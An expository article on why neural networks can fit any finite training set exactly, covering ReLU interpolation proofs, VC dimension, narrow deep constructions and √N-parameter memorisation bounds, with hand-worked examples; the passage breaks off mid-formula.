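# Neural networks that fit any finite training set exactly, and what a perfect fit says about generalisation

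## What does it mean for a network to interpolate its training set?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to bring the function's outputs close to the known answers for a collection of examples, called the training set. The network interpolates the training set when its outputs match the answers on every example. The term comes from numerical analysis, where interpolation means running a curve through every point in a given set.

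Large neural networks often match their training data perfectly and still predict well on new cases. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, call this benign interpolation. Statisticians long treated a perfect match as a warning sign, because data contain errors and a function that reproduces them should predict badly on new cases. Researchers still disagree about how to explain benign interpolation.

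### The fully connected network

The simplest kind of network is fully connected. It takes a list of d numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a sequence of layers made up of units. Each unit multiplies every output of the previous layer by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

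Write h₀ for the input x, and collect the weights of layer k in a matrix Aₖ and its biases in a vector bₖ. The layer formula is then

hₖ = ReLU(Aₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ), for k = 1, 2, …, L,

where ReLU acts on each entry separately. The output layer does the same sum without the ReLU: f(x) = Ah + b, where h is the output of layer L. The L layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Their number L is the depth of the network, and the width W is the number of units in the widest of them. (Some authors count the output layer too, so depths can differ by one from paper to paper.)

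Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, draw a network with three inputs, hidden layers of four, three and four units, and two outputs. Its depth is three and its width is four. Each unit has one weight for every incoming number plus one bias, so the first hidden layer has 4 × (3 + 1) = 16 parameters, the second 3 × (4 + 1) = 15, the third 4 × (3 + 1) = 16 and the output layer 2 × (4 + 1) = 10, for a total of P = 57. The architecture consists of the layer sizes and the nonlinear function. The designer fixes it in advance, and training changes only the 57 parameters.

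A network with one input, two hidden units and one output is small enough to evaluate by hand. One setting of its seven parameters gives

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1).

The graph is flat at zero until x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, and falls from there on. The outputs at x = 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 0. If those three input-output pairs are the training set, this network interpolates it. Without the ReLU, a stack of layers with one input and one output computes a straight line, however many parameters it has, and no straight line passes through these three points.

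### Training sets and loss functions

A training set consists of N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), each an input and its target. In regression the target is a number or a list of numbers. In classification it is a category, usually called a label.

A loss function turns the mismatch between output and target into a single number, and the training loss is the average of that number over the N examples. For regression the standard choice is squared loss:

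(1/N) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

This is zero exactly when every output equals its target.

Classification mostly uses cross-entropy loss. With two classes, coded 0 and 1, the output f(x) first goes through the function p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The result serves as an estimated probability that the answer is class 1. The training loss is

−(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ))].

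For each example, one of the two terms is zero, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. With more than two classes, the network has one output per class, and the loss is still minus the log-probability of the right class.

Unlike squared loss, cross-entropy never reaches zero. For an example of class 1, an output of 0 means a predicted probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. An output of 5 gives a loss of 0.0067, and an output of 10 gives about 0.000045. Once a two-class network classifies every training example correctly, each doubling of all its output layer's parameters lowers the loss further. Liu, Cai and Li (2025), in *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation*, therefore single out "finite-norm interpolation", where the loss reaches its lowest possible value at parameters of bounded size. Squared loss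 allows this, but cross-entropy on separable classes does not, because it approaches its lowest value only as the parameters grow without limit.

The 0-1 loss counts mistakes. It is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, and its average over the training set is the training error. A small change in the parameters usually changes no predicted class, so the loss stays the same and gives the common training methods no gradient to follow.

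### Three senses of a perfect fit

In the strictest sense, a network fits its training set when f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i. Theorems about what networks can represent tend to use this sense. For instance, in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, Yang and Yang (2026) look for the smallest ReLU network that can satisfy the equation for every dataset of a given kind. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) works with the set of all parameter settings that give exactly zero loss on every training example.

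A looser definition requires only that every output lie within some tolerance ε of its target. Computers store numbers to finite precision, so this is normally the most that anyone can check on a trained network. A tiny average loss does not show that every output is close to its target, because a single example can still have a much larger error. With 10,000 examples and an average squared loss of one millionth, the error might be 0.001 on every example, or 0.1 on one example and zero on the rest.

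For classification, the sense of interpolation that matters in practice is predicting the right class for every training example, which is a much weaker requirement than matching every target exactly. Suppose a network outputs 0.51 for every example of class 1 and 0.49 for every example of class 0, with the threshold at 0.5. It makes no mistakes, but its squared loss is about 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always outputting 0.5. *How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026), which studies linear two-class classifiers, uses "interpolators" to mean parameter settings with zero training error.

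With targets 0 and 1, exact equality implies a fit within any given tolerance, and a fit within a tolerance below 0.5 implies correct classes. Neither converse holds. A proof of exact interpolation therefore covers classification too, but 100% training accuracy in an experiment doesn't show how close the outputs were to the targets. Researchers usually require equality for regression and correct classes for classification, which is a sensible convention.

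A function has only one output for each input, so no function, neural or otherwise, can interpolate a training set in which the same input appears with different targets. If an input appears twice, with targets 0 and 1, the best output under squared loss is 0.5, which leaves an average loss of 0.25 on the pair.

This happens in real data. ImageNet-1k is a standard collection of over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) found images in it that are identical pixel for pixel, and pairs of classes with overlapping definitions, such as "laptop" and "notebook". No function could fit two copies of one photograph if one were labelled "laptop" and the other "notebook". But a function can give any labels to two photographs that differ in a single pixel, because they are distinct inputs.

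If no input in the training set has two different labels, an interpolating function trivially exists, such as a lookup table that stores the N labels and returns zero for every other input. Showing that a finite network can also fit the data exactly requires a proof.

### Away from the training inputs

A fitted function has an output for every possible input, so we can judge it on the training inputs, on new inputs from the same source, or on inputs unlike any in the training set.

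Learning theory makes the strong assumption, which Sterkenburg and colleagues spell out, that training examples and new examples are independent draws from one fixed, unknown probability distribution. The function's true risk is the probability that it misclassifies a new draw. Experimenters can't compute this without knowing the distribution, so they estimate it with the test error, which is the function's error rate on labelled examples kept out of training.

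Even an ideal predictor may be unable to reach zero test error, because labels can be wrong and the input does not always determine the answer. The lowest error that any predictor could achieve is called the Bayes risk. Wrong or random targets among the training examples are called label noise, and researchers often add it on purpose. Suppose the input fully determines the correct label in a two-class problem, and someone flips 10% of all labels at random. The best predictor gives the correct label everywhere and still disagrees with 10% of new labels from this noisy source. A network that interpolates the noisy training set has zero training error but a true risk of at least 10%, so the gap between them is at least 10 points however large N becomes. The best predictor has no error when scored against the clean labels, so test error under label noise is hard to interpret without knowing which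 labels the experimenters used for scoring.

Naturally occurring label noise, unlike random flips, can follow a pattern. The ImageNet class "tiger cat" is defined as a cat with a striped coat, but Kisel and colleagues found that it contains many actual tigers. A separate image model classified 23.8% of the class's training images as tigers. A network could learn errors like these and reproduce them on new images.

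The same-source assumption no longer helps with inputs unlike the training data. Petersen and Zech give the example of a coffee drinker who rates coffees to predict the quality of untried ones, but never buys any that cost less than one euro. The ratings contain no information about cheap coffee. This hardly affects predictions about coffees the drinker later chooses, since few of those will be cheap. A test set gathered the same way would not reveal this gap in the ratings.

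In practice, the boundary between the two cases is blurry. The collectors of ImageNet's validation images, which are used as a test set, tried to repeat the procedure used for the training images up to three years earlier. Yet the "canoe" class contains mainly canoes in the training set, with some kayaks and other boats, and only kayaks in the validation set.

### Counting parameters and counting labellings

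An overparametrised network has more parameters than there are target values to fit. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) puts the boundary at P = qN, where q is the number of outputs. The 57-parameter network above has two outputs, so it is overparametrised for up to 28 examples. Petersen and Zech compare well-known image classifiers with the 1.2 million training images of the ImageNet competition. All the classifiers have more parameters than there were images, the largest by a factor of about 1,000. That comparison counts one target per image. Counting one for each of the 1,000 class outputs would give 1.2 billion targets.

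Parameter counts are a rough guide to flexibility. For two-class problems, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures flexibility directly, as the size of the largest set of inputs that an architecture can label in every possible way.

The standard example is a straight line in the plane, with label 1 on one side and label 0 on the other. There are eight ways to label the three corners of a triangle. If all three labels agree, a line that passes to one side of the triangle can produce them. Otherwise one corner differs from the other two, and a line can separate it from them. So a line can label these three points in all eight ways.

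No four points allow this. If one of them lies inside the triangle formed by the others, or on its edge, suppose that point is labelled 1 and the rest 0. Any line with all three corners on one side has the whole triangle on that side, including the fourth point, so no line can separate the labels. If no point lies in such a triangle, the four are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross. Suppose the ends of one diagonal are labelled 1 and the ends of the other 0. A line separating the labels would have the two diagonals on opposite sides, which is impossible because they cross. The VC dimension is therefore three.

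Lines in the plane have VC dimension three and also three parameters, two weights and a bias, but the VC dimension does not always equal the number of parameters. The rule "label x as 1 when sin(wx) ≥ 0" has one parameter, w, and infinite VC dimension. Classical learning theory uses the VC dimension to bound how far true risk can exceed training error.

A VC dimension of at least N requires only one set of N points that can be fitted under every labelling. A straight line cannot separate three points in a row when the middle label differs from the outer two, but its VC dimension is still three because it can fit every labelling of three points in a triangle. Memorisation capacity is a stricter measure. It is the largest N for which an architecture can fit every labelling of every admissible set of N inputs. If any distinct points are admissible, the line's memorisation capacity is two. Yang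 and Yang note that, because of this difference between the two measures, a lower bound on the size of a deep network derived from VC dimension is relatively weak.

### Existence, training and prediction

Discussions of perfect fit often conflate three questions: whether some setting of the parameters interpolates the data, whether training finds such a setting, and whether the resulting function predicts well on new data. The answers can differ greatly, as the network with two hidden units shows.

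The formula above fits all three points, but training may not find a perfect fit. Training usually means some form of gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps in the direction that lowers the training loss. Suppose it starts from weights at which both hidden units receive negative totals at x = 0, 1 and 2. Both units then output zero on the entire training set, and small changes to their weights don't affect the loss. Only the bias of the output unit still affects it. Gradient descent moves this bias to the average target, 1/3, and stays there with a squared loss of 2/9. Petersen and Zech call hidden units like these dead neurons.

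As for prediction, add a third hidden unit and consider

g(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + c ReLU(x − 2).

The new term is zero at all three training inputs, so g interpolates the data with zero training loss for every value of c. Its output at x = 3 is c − 1, which can be any number. If the true curve is a single bump that returns to zero and stays there, c = 1 gives the right answer at x = 3, but if the curve keeps falling, c = 0 does.

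## Why can a finite network fit any finite training set?

For any N distinct inputs and any N target numbers, some ReLU network with one hidden layer of N units outputs exactly the target for each input. The proof is short and shows how to choose the weights. The inputs are ordered along a line, and each one gets a hidden unit that corrects the output there without changing it at any earlier input.

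*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) proves the theorem in this form, alongside a better-known experiment in which image classifiers fitted random labels. Older proofs exist for other activation functions (the fixed nonlinear function inside each unit).

### One hidden unit per example

The inputs are lists of d numbers, which have no natural order. So pick a direction a, itself a list of d numbers, and replace each input xᵢ with its projection

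tᵢ = a · xᵢ,

the sum of the entries of xᵢ, each multiplied by the matching entry of a.

The N projections must all differ. Two inputs share a projection only when a · (xᵢ − xⱼ) = 0. Because xᵢ and xⱼ are distinct, the directions that satisfy this equation form a flat set through the origin with one dimension fewer than the whole space, such as a line in the plane. There is one such set for each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and finitely many of them cannot fill the space. Any direction outside all of these sets gives N different projections, and a random direction lies outside them with probability one. This is the only step in the proof that requires the inputs to be distinct.

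Now number the examples so that t₁ < t₂ < … < t_N, and place one threshold just before each projection:

b₁ < t₁ < b₂ < t₂ < … < b_N < t_N.

Hidden unit j computes ReLU(a · x − bⱼ), and the network is

f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ ReLU(a · x − bⱼ).

Write Aᵢⱼ = ReLU(tᵢ − bⱼ) for the output of unit j at input i. Unit j outputs zero at every input before xⱼ, because those projections lie below its threshold, and a positive number at xⱼ and every later input. The matrix A therefore has zeros above its diagonal and positive numbers on it. To interpolate, the output weights must satisfy

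A₁₁w₁ = y₁
A₂₁w₁ + A₂₂w₂ = y₂
A₃₁w₁ + A₃₂w₂ + A₃₃w₃ = y₃

and so on down to row N. The top equation gives w₁. With w₁ known, the next gives w₂, and in general

wᵢ = (yᵢ − Σⱼ﹤ᵢ Aᵢⱼwⱼ) / Aᵢᵢ.

The division is always possible because Aᵢᵢ = tᵢ − bᵢ is positive. So the equations have a solution for any targets, which completes the proof.

The choice of a and the thresholds does not depend on the targets, so one hidden layer works for every labelling of the same inputs, and only the output weights change. Setting an output bias to y₁ makes unit 1 unnecessary, leaving the other output weights to solve for.

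The weights can be large. Between bⱼ and bⱼ₊₁, the graph of f against the projection has slope w₁ + … + wⱼ. If two neighbouring projections lie 0.001 apart and their targets are 0 and 1, the slope must reach at least 1,000 somewhere between them.

The construction uses d numbers for the direction, N thresholds and N output weights, which gives the 2N + d weights in the theorem of Zhang and colleagues. All N units share the direction, so this total counts it only once. In an ordinary fully connected network, each unit has its own d weights, so the same network has P = N(d + 2) + 1 parameters. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training examples, which Zhang and colleagues cropped to 2,352 numbers each. For these images, 2N + d is 102,352 and P is 117,700,001.

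A second hidden layer removes most of the excess parameters. The first hidden layer has one unit, which computes a · x + c, with c large enough to keep the result positive at every training input. The next layer has N units, which apply the thresholds. The ordinary parameter count is then 3N + d + 2, or 152,354 for CIFAR-10.

### Four points worked by hand

Suppose the inputs are the corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with targets 0, 1, 1 and 0. The target is 1 when exactly one coordinate is 1, a rule known as exclusive or. No straight line can separate the points with target 1 from the points with target 0.

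The direction (1, 0) would be a bad choice, since it projects both (0, 0) and (0, 1) to 0, and their targets differ. The direction (1, 2) gives t = x₁ + 2x₂, which takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 at the four corners. Place the thresholds at −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The four hidden units then have these outputs:

| Input | t | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
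| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Solve from the top. The equation 0.5w₁ = 0 gives w₁ = 0. The next row leaves 0.5w₂ = 1, so w₂ = 2. Then 1.5 × 2 + 0.5w₃ = 1 gives w₃ = −4, and 2.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 4 + 0.5w₄ = 0 gives w₄ = 2. The network is

f(x) = 2 ReLU(t − 0.5) − 4 ReLU(t − 1.5) + 2 ReLU(t − 2.5), with t = x₁ + 2x₂.

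Its outputs match all four targets:

- at (0, 0), every unit in the formula outputs zero, so f = 0;
- at (1, 0), f = 2 × 0.5 = 1;
- at (0, 1), f = 2 × 1.5 − 4 × 0.5 = 1;
- at (1, 1), f = 2 × 2.5 − 4 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.

By the theorem's count, the network has ten parameters: two for the direction, four thresholds and four output weights. Unit 1 has an output weight of zero for these targets, but the network needs it to fit other targets. If the targets were 1, 0, 0 and 0, the same hidden layer would fit them with output weights 2, −6, 8 and −8.

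### Which activation functions work

The earliest results concern threshold units, which output 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, credits Nilsson with an early proof that a network with one hidden layer can split any finite set of points into any two classes. By 1988 researchers knew that N − 1 threshold units were enough for N points. Baum's *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* (1988) lowered the number to N/d, rounded up, for points in general position, meaning that no d + 1 of them lie on one hyperplane (the d-dimensional counterpart of a line in the plane). Baum also showed some labellings need that many. For 50,000 images of 2,352 numbers each, this reduces the number of units from 49,999 to 22.

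Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, covered arbitrary target numbers. They projected and sorted the inputs as above, but used activation functions that rise from 0 to 1 and reach both values. Unit i can then output exactly 0 at every input before the i-th and exactly 1 from the i-th onward. Its output weight is yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁, the amount by which the network's output must change between input i − 1 and input i.

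Huang and Babri (1998), in *Upper bounds on the number of hidden neurons in feedforward networks*, extended the N-unit result to any bounded nonlinear activation function that levels off in at least one direction. Their result excludes ReLU, which grows without bound. Pinkus (1999), in *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks*, covered ReLU by showing that N hidden units suffice for every continuous activation function that is not a polynomial. Constantinescu and Popescu (2024), in *Approximation and interpolation of deep neural networks*, refined Pinkus's proof so that it no longer needs continuity.

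Their argument uses the same projections tᵢ but not a triangular matrix. Let σ be the activation function. A hidden unit with input weights ua and threshold b outputs σ(utᵢ − b) at input i, where the number u scales the direction a. Each unit gives a list of N outputs, one for each input. If we can find N units whose lists are linearly independent, those lists are the columns of an invertible matrix, and we can solve for output weights that fit any targets, as before.

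Suppose no such N units exist. Then the lists of all possible units lie in a space of fewer than N dimensions, so there are numbers c₁, …, c_N, not all zero, with

Σᵢ cᵢ σ(utᵢ − b) = 0 for every u and b.

Assume for now that σ is smooth. Differentiating k times with respect to u and then setting u = 0 gives

σ⁽ᵏ⁾(−b) Σᵢ cᵢtᵢᵏ = 0,

where σ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th derivative. Because σ is not a polynomial, none of its derivatives is zero everywhere. For each k some b therefore makes the left-hand factor nonzero, and the sum must vanish:

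Σᵢ cᵢtᵢᵏ = 0 for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1.

It follows that Σᵢ cᵢp(tᵢ) = 0 for every polynomial p of degree at most N − 1. One such polynomial equals 1 at t₁ and 0 at all the other projections, so c₁ = 0. By the same argument, every other cᵢ is zero, which is a contradiction.

ReLU is not smooth at its corner, so the proof replaces σ with a smooth weighted average of its values over a narrow range of shifts. The equation for the cᵢ holds for every b, so it also holds for the averaged function. If the averaged function were a polynomial of degree N − 2 or less for every width of the range, however narrow, σ would be one too. Since σ is not, the proof works for some narrow range.

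This proof shows that suitable hidden weights exist but doesn't give their values. For ReLU, the triangular construction is more useful because anyone can carry it out.

### Why a polynomial of fixed degree fails

The argument above uses derivatives only up to order N − 1, so it also works for a polynomial activation function of degree N − 1 or more. But the required degree grows with the size of the training set.

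Suppose the activation function is a polynomial of degree m. Each hidden unit applies it to a weighted sum of the inputs, so the output of a network with one hidden layer is a polynomial of degree at most m in the d inputs. More units change its coefficients but can't raise its degree. Such a polynomial has

(d + m)! / (d! m!)

coefficients, and its values at N inputs depend linearly on them. If N exceeds the number of coefficients, some lists of targets are out of reach. (Constantinescu and Popescu prove this too, but their count leaves out the constant term and is one too low.)

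With one input and the activation function z², for example, the output is always a parabola, or a straight line as a special case. Every function of this kind satisfies

f(3) = 3f(2) − 3f(1) + f(0).

If f equals 0, 1 and 0 at the points 0, 1 and 2, it equals −3 at 3, so no number of squaring units can make f equal 1 there.

The limit is high when inputs have many dimensions. With squaring units and 2,352 input dimensions, it is 2,769,481 examples, well above the 50,000 training examples in CIFAR-10. Even below the limit, a network can fit every labelling only if the inputs satisfy no special polynomial relation. If the inputs all lay on one line, for instance, squaring units could fit arbitrary labels for only three of them.

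Depth raises the limit because composing polynomials multiplies their degrees. Sixteen layers of squaring units give degree 2¹⁶ = 65,536, which is enough to fit any 50,000 distinct inputs. Constantinescu and Popescu use this to show that deep networks can interpolate any finite training set with any activation function whose graph is not a straight line.

### Deeper networks and several outputs

Real networks usually have many hidden layers, and the one-layer proof extends to them. A ReLU unit with input weight 1 and bias 0 copies a non-negative number from the layer before. If the number may be negative, the network can first add a constant large enough to make it non-negative, then subtract that constant at the output.

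A ReLU network of any depth can therefore interpolate N points if one of its hidden layers has at least N units. In each layer before the wide one, a single unit carries the projection a · x, raised by a constant. The wide layer applies the N thresholds. In each layer after it, a single unit carries f(x), also raised by a constant. All other units get outgoing weights of zero. The constants need only be large enough to keep the carried values from going negative on the training inputs. On other inputs, a carried value may fall below zero and ReLU will set it to zero, so the deep network's output can differ from the shallow one's.

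Depth can also replace width. The output is a sum of N terms wⱼ ReLU(a · x − bⱼ), which can be split into k blocks, with each of k hidden layers computing one block. Every layer then needs N/k units for its block, one unit to carry the projection and one to carry the running total. For the four corners and k = 2, the terms in the first layer contribute 5 at the input (1, 1), and those in the second contribute −6 + 1, which brings the total to the target of 0. Zhang and colleagues obtain a similar trade-off, with width proportional to N/k at depth k, using a different construction in which each layer fits the points in one stretch of the line and extra units select the right layer's answer.

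These networks all have at least N hidden units, but far fewer are enough. *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (2018) shows that two hidden layers of about 2√N units each are sufficient, and Yang and Yang use networks with even fewer parameters, which can be narrower if they are deeper.

If each target is a list of q numbers, the outputs can share a hidden layer. Each output has its own weights, found by solving the triangular system with the same matrix A and that output's column of targets. The theorem's parameter count rises from 2N + d to (q + 1)N + d, which is 552,352 for CIFAR-10 with one output for each of its ten classes.

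### Two units per layer

Taking k = N in the layer-by-layer sum gives a network of width three and depth N. Hernández and Zuazua (2024) reduced the width to two in *Constructive Universal Approximation and Finite Sample Memorization by Narrow Deep ReLU Networks*. For N distinct inputs in M classes, they construct a network with 2N + 4M − 1 layers, counting the output layer, that outputs the correct class number for every input.

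Their method merges all the examples of a class into a single point. The opening layer projects the inputs to a line, as before. After that, pairs of units do the merging. Suppose four points sit at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3 and belong to classes A, B, A and C. The two A's have a B between them. Apply the units

h₁ = ReLU(t − 1.5) and h₂ = ReLU(0.5 − t),

and then, in the following layer,

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 0.75) and ReLU(0.25 − h₁ − h₂).

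| t | Class | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | B | (0, 0) | (0, 0.25) |
| 2 | A | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | C | (1.5, 0) | (0.75, 0) |

One layer bends the line into a corner, with B at the corner and the A's on different arms. In the next layer, both units output zero on a diagonal strip that contains the two A's and no other training points, so the A's map to the same point and no later layer can separate them. The other classes stay apart, though in general this requires choosing the strip's slopes carefully.

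Merging takes two layers per example in the worst case, or 2N in all. The M merged points are then in no particular order, and another 2M + 1 layers sort them by class number. One layer sends a single point alone to (0, 0), and the next projects the plane back to a line along which (0, 0) comes last. The final 2M − 3 layers stretch the gaps until the points sit at 0, 1, …, M − 1. With the opening projection, the total is 2N + 4M − 1 layers.

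A network of width one cannot fit every training set. Along any line through the input space, the output of a single ReLU unit either never falls or never rises, and the same is true of a chain of such units. The output therefore cannot go from 0 up to 1 and back to 0, as three points in a row may require, so the smallest possible width is two. Hernández and Zuazua designed their network for the worst case and do not claim that its depth is minimal. For CIFAR-10 their formula gives 100,039 layers. If every example had a different target, M would equal N and the depth would be 6N − 1.

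### Fitting points and approximating functions

The universal approximation theorem is the better-known result about what neural networks can represent. Cybenko proved it in the late 1980s, as did Hornik and colleagues independently. It covers continuous functions on a closed, bounded region, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. For any such function g and any tolerance ε > 0, some network with one hidden layer stays within ε of g at every point of the region. The number of hidden units needed depends on g and ε, and Hornik and colleagues left open how large it is.

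Interpolation requires a network to equal its targets only at the N training points, and N units are enough for this whatever the targets are. Matching a function on a whole interval can be impossible. For example, a ReLU network with one input cannot equal x² everywhere from 0 to 1, because its graph is made of finitely many straight pieces. Ten units that bend the graph at 0, 0.1, …, 0.9 can make it equal x² at the eleven points 0, 0.1, …, 1. Midway between neighbouring points, the network is off by 0.0025. Reducing that error to 0.000025 takes a hundred pieces.

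For networks with one hidden layer, universal approximation implies interpolation. Some continuous function passes through the N training pairs, and networks can approximate it closely enough to bring their outputs at the training inputs arbitrarily close to the targets. The lists of N outputs that networks can produce form a linear space, because sums and multiples of networks are also networks. If this space had fewer than N dimensions, some list of targets would lie a fixed distance from it. The space must therefore contain every list of targets, and the outputs of some N hidden units are enough to span it.

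Fitting a function at finitely many points puts no limit on the error between them. Hernández and Zuazua fit N points with a network whose depth does not depend on the input dimension d. They also construct networks of width d + 1 that approximate functions over a region to within an average error of ε. For functions whose rate of change is bounded on average, their bound on the depth grows in proportion to (1/ε)ᵈ, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 2ᵈ.

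Hernández and Zuazua cite a proof that ReLU networks with d inputs and one output need width at least max(d, 2) to approximate every function on a region in this average sense. With three or more inputs, a network of width two can therefore match some functions exactly at a million points in the region and still be far off on average, however many layers it has.

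## How few parameters are enough, and what does the saving cost?

All the networks worked out above use more than N parameters to fit N examples. Some training sets require about that many. But if the inputs are at least some minimum distance apart and the targets come from a finite list of labels, about √N parameters can be enough. For a million examples, that means thousands of parameters. However, some of the weights then need about √N bits each, far more than computers normally store for a number.

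### Training sets that require about N parameters

Yang and Yang conclude that a ReLU architecture needs at least N parameters to fit every possible list of targets between 0 and 1 at N distinct inputs, however far apart the inputs are. With the inputs fixed, each setting of the architecture's P parameters gives a list of N outputs, so the architecture defines a map from P-dimensional space into N-dimensional space. This map is continuous and consists of polynomial pieces, so it cannot raise dimension. With one parameter and two inputs, for example, the pairs of outputs trace a curve in the plane, and such a curve cannot fill a square. The possible lists of targets fill an N-dimensional cube, so P must be at least N.

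This argument fails with just two labels, because N inputs then have only 2ᴺ possible labellings. The lower limit on parameters comes instead from the positions of the inputs. Sontag (1997), in *Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position' Requires (k − 1)/2 Parameters*, proved that for a broad family of functions with P parameters, some sets of 2P + 2 inputs have a labelling that no setting of the parameters can produce. Siegel (2024), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, states that a ReLU network therefore needs at least (N − 1)/2 parameters to fit every labelling of every set of N distinct inputs.

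Sontag's bad sets come in open regions, so a bad set stays bad if every point moves slightly. They are therefore not rare coincidences like three points exactly in a row. But the theorem doesn't give the size of these regions. They may contain only sets in which some points nearly coincide, in which case requiring a minimum distance δ between inputs would exclude them all.

### A lower bound of order √N

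Even with separated inputs and two labels, P cannot fall much below √N, because of a bound on the VC dimension. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that a ReLU network with P parameters and U units has VC dimension at most a constant times PU.

A short way to see this, which Siegel and Yang and Yang both use in related proofs, is to count labellings. At a given input, each hidden unit is either on (its total is positive) or off. Once we fix which units are on, the ReLUs disappear, and every unit's total is a polynomial in the parameters, of degree at most L + 1. So take N inputs, go through all 2ᵁ on-off patterns for each, and write down the U + 1 polynomials for the hidden units and the output. That makes

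M = N · 2ᵁ · (U + 1)

polynomials in P variables. Their signs determine which units are really on, layer by layer, and then the predicted label at every input.

Warren's lemma, a result from 1968, limits how many combinations of signs M polynomials can have. If their degree is at most D and M is at least P, the number is at most 2(2eMD/P)ᴾ. To produce all 2ᴺ labellings, the network therefore needs

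2ᴺ ≤ 2(2eMD/P)ᴾ, with D = L + 1.

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

N ≤ 1 + P · [U + log₂(2eN(U + 1)(L + 1)/P)].

The logarithm grows too slowly to matter much, so N is at most a constant times PU. Each unit has at least one parameter of its own, so U is at most P, and N is at most a constant times P², a bound Goldberg and Jerrum had already proved in 1995. So P must be at least of order √N. The argument allows weights of any precision.

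### Fitting one set of points and fitting every set

The VC dimension concerns the most favourable set of inputs, and Bartlett and colleagues describe a set that nearly reaches the bound. Each input encodes a pair (j, i), with j running from 1 to n and i from 1 to m. The network has n special weights, each with m binary digits, and the i-th digit of weight j is the label of the pair (j, i). The first layer selects weight j and the later layers read out its i-th digit. With the right digits, the network can therefore give the mn inputs any combination of labels. For m = n = 1,000, their formula gives 33,002 parameters for a million inputs.

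Sontag's bound implies that the same network cannot fit every labelling of every set of 66,006 distinct inputs. The favourable million inputs are easy to fit because, unlike photographs, they contain information about which weight to select and which digit to read.

In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) showed that √N parameters are enough to fit every separated set of N points, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier construction, by Park and colleagues, used on the order of N^(2/3) parameters. The new one stores the inputs in the weights along with the labels, so the network can use an input to find its label.

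### Packing a training set into a few large weights

The construction takes N inputs of length at most r, at least δ apart, with labels from C classes. It has three stages, and no layer needs more than 12 units.

**Projection.** A single unit projects each input to a number, as in the one-layer proof, but now the projections must also stay well apart. Some direction shrinks the distances between inputs by a factor of no more than N²√(πd). Multiplying by 2N²√(πd)/δ then leaves neighbouring projections at least 2 apart. Their integer parts are therefore all different, and all lie between 0 and

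R = 10rN²√(πd)/δ.

**Finding the block.** Sort the projections and cut them into blocks of S neighbours. For each block, write the integer parts one after another in binary and treat the result as one large integer u. Do the same with the labels to get an integer w. Here are six examples with projections 1.3, 3.5, 6.4, 9.0, 12.2 and 15.1, in two blocks of three, with four digits for each integer part and one for each label:

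| Integer parts | In binary | u | Labels | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 6 | 0001 0011 0110 | 310 | 1, 0, 1 | 5 |
| 9, 12, 15 | 1001 1100 1111 | 2511 | 0, 1, 1 | 3 |

To select the right pair of integers, the network tests whether the projection t lies in a block's range from a to b, using

ReLU(1 − ReLU(2a − 2t)) + ReLU(1 − ReLU(2t − 2b)) − 1.

This equals 1 inside the range and 0 anywhere more than half a unit outside it. The network multiplies the result by the block's u and by its w, and adds each product to a separate running total. After the last block, the totals equal the u and w of the right block.

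The network now reads the binary digits of u and w from left to right. For the input with projection 6.4, u = 310 and w = 5. The first four digits of u give 1, and 6.4 does not lie between 1 and 2, so the network ignores the first digit of w. The next four give 3, which does not match either. The last four give 6, which matches because 6.4 lies between 6 and 7, so the network outputs the last digit of w, 1, which is the correct label. If an input matches no stored number, the network outputs zero, whatever the correct label is.

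Reading a digit takes a little care, because a ReLU network is continuous and digits jump. Vardi and colleagues use the tent function

φ(z) = ReLU(ReLU(2z) − ReLU(4z − 2)),

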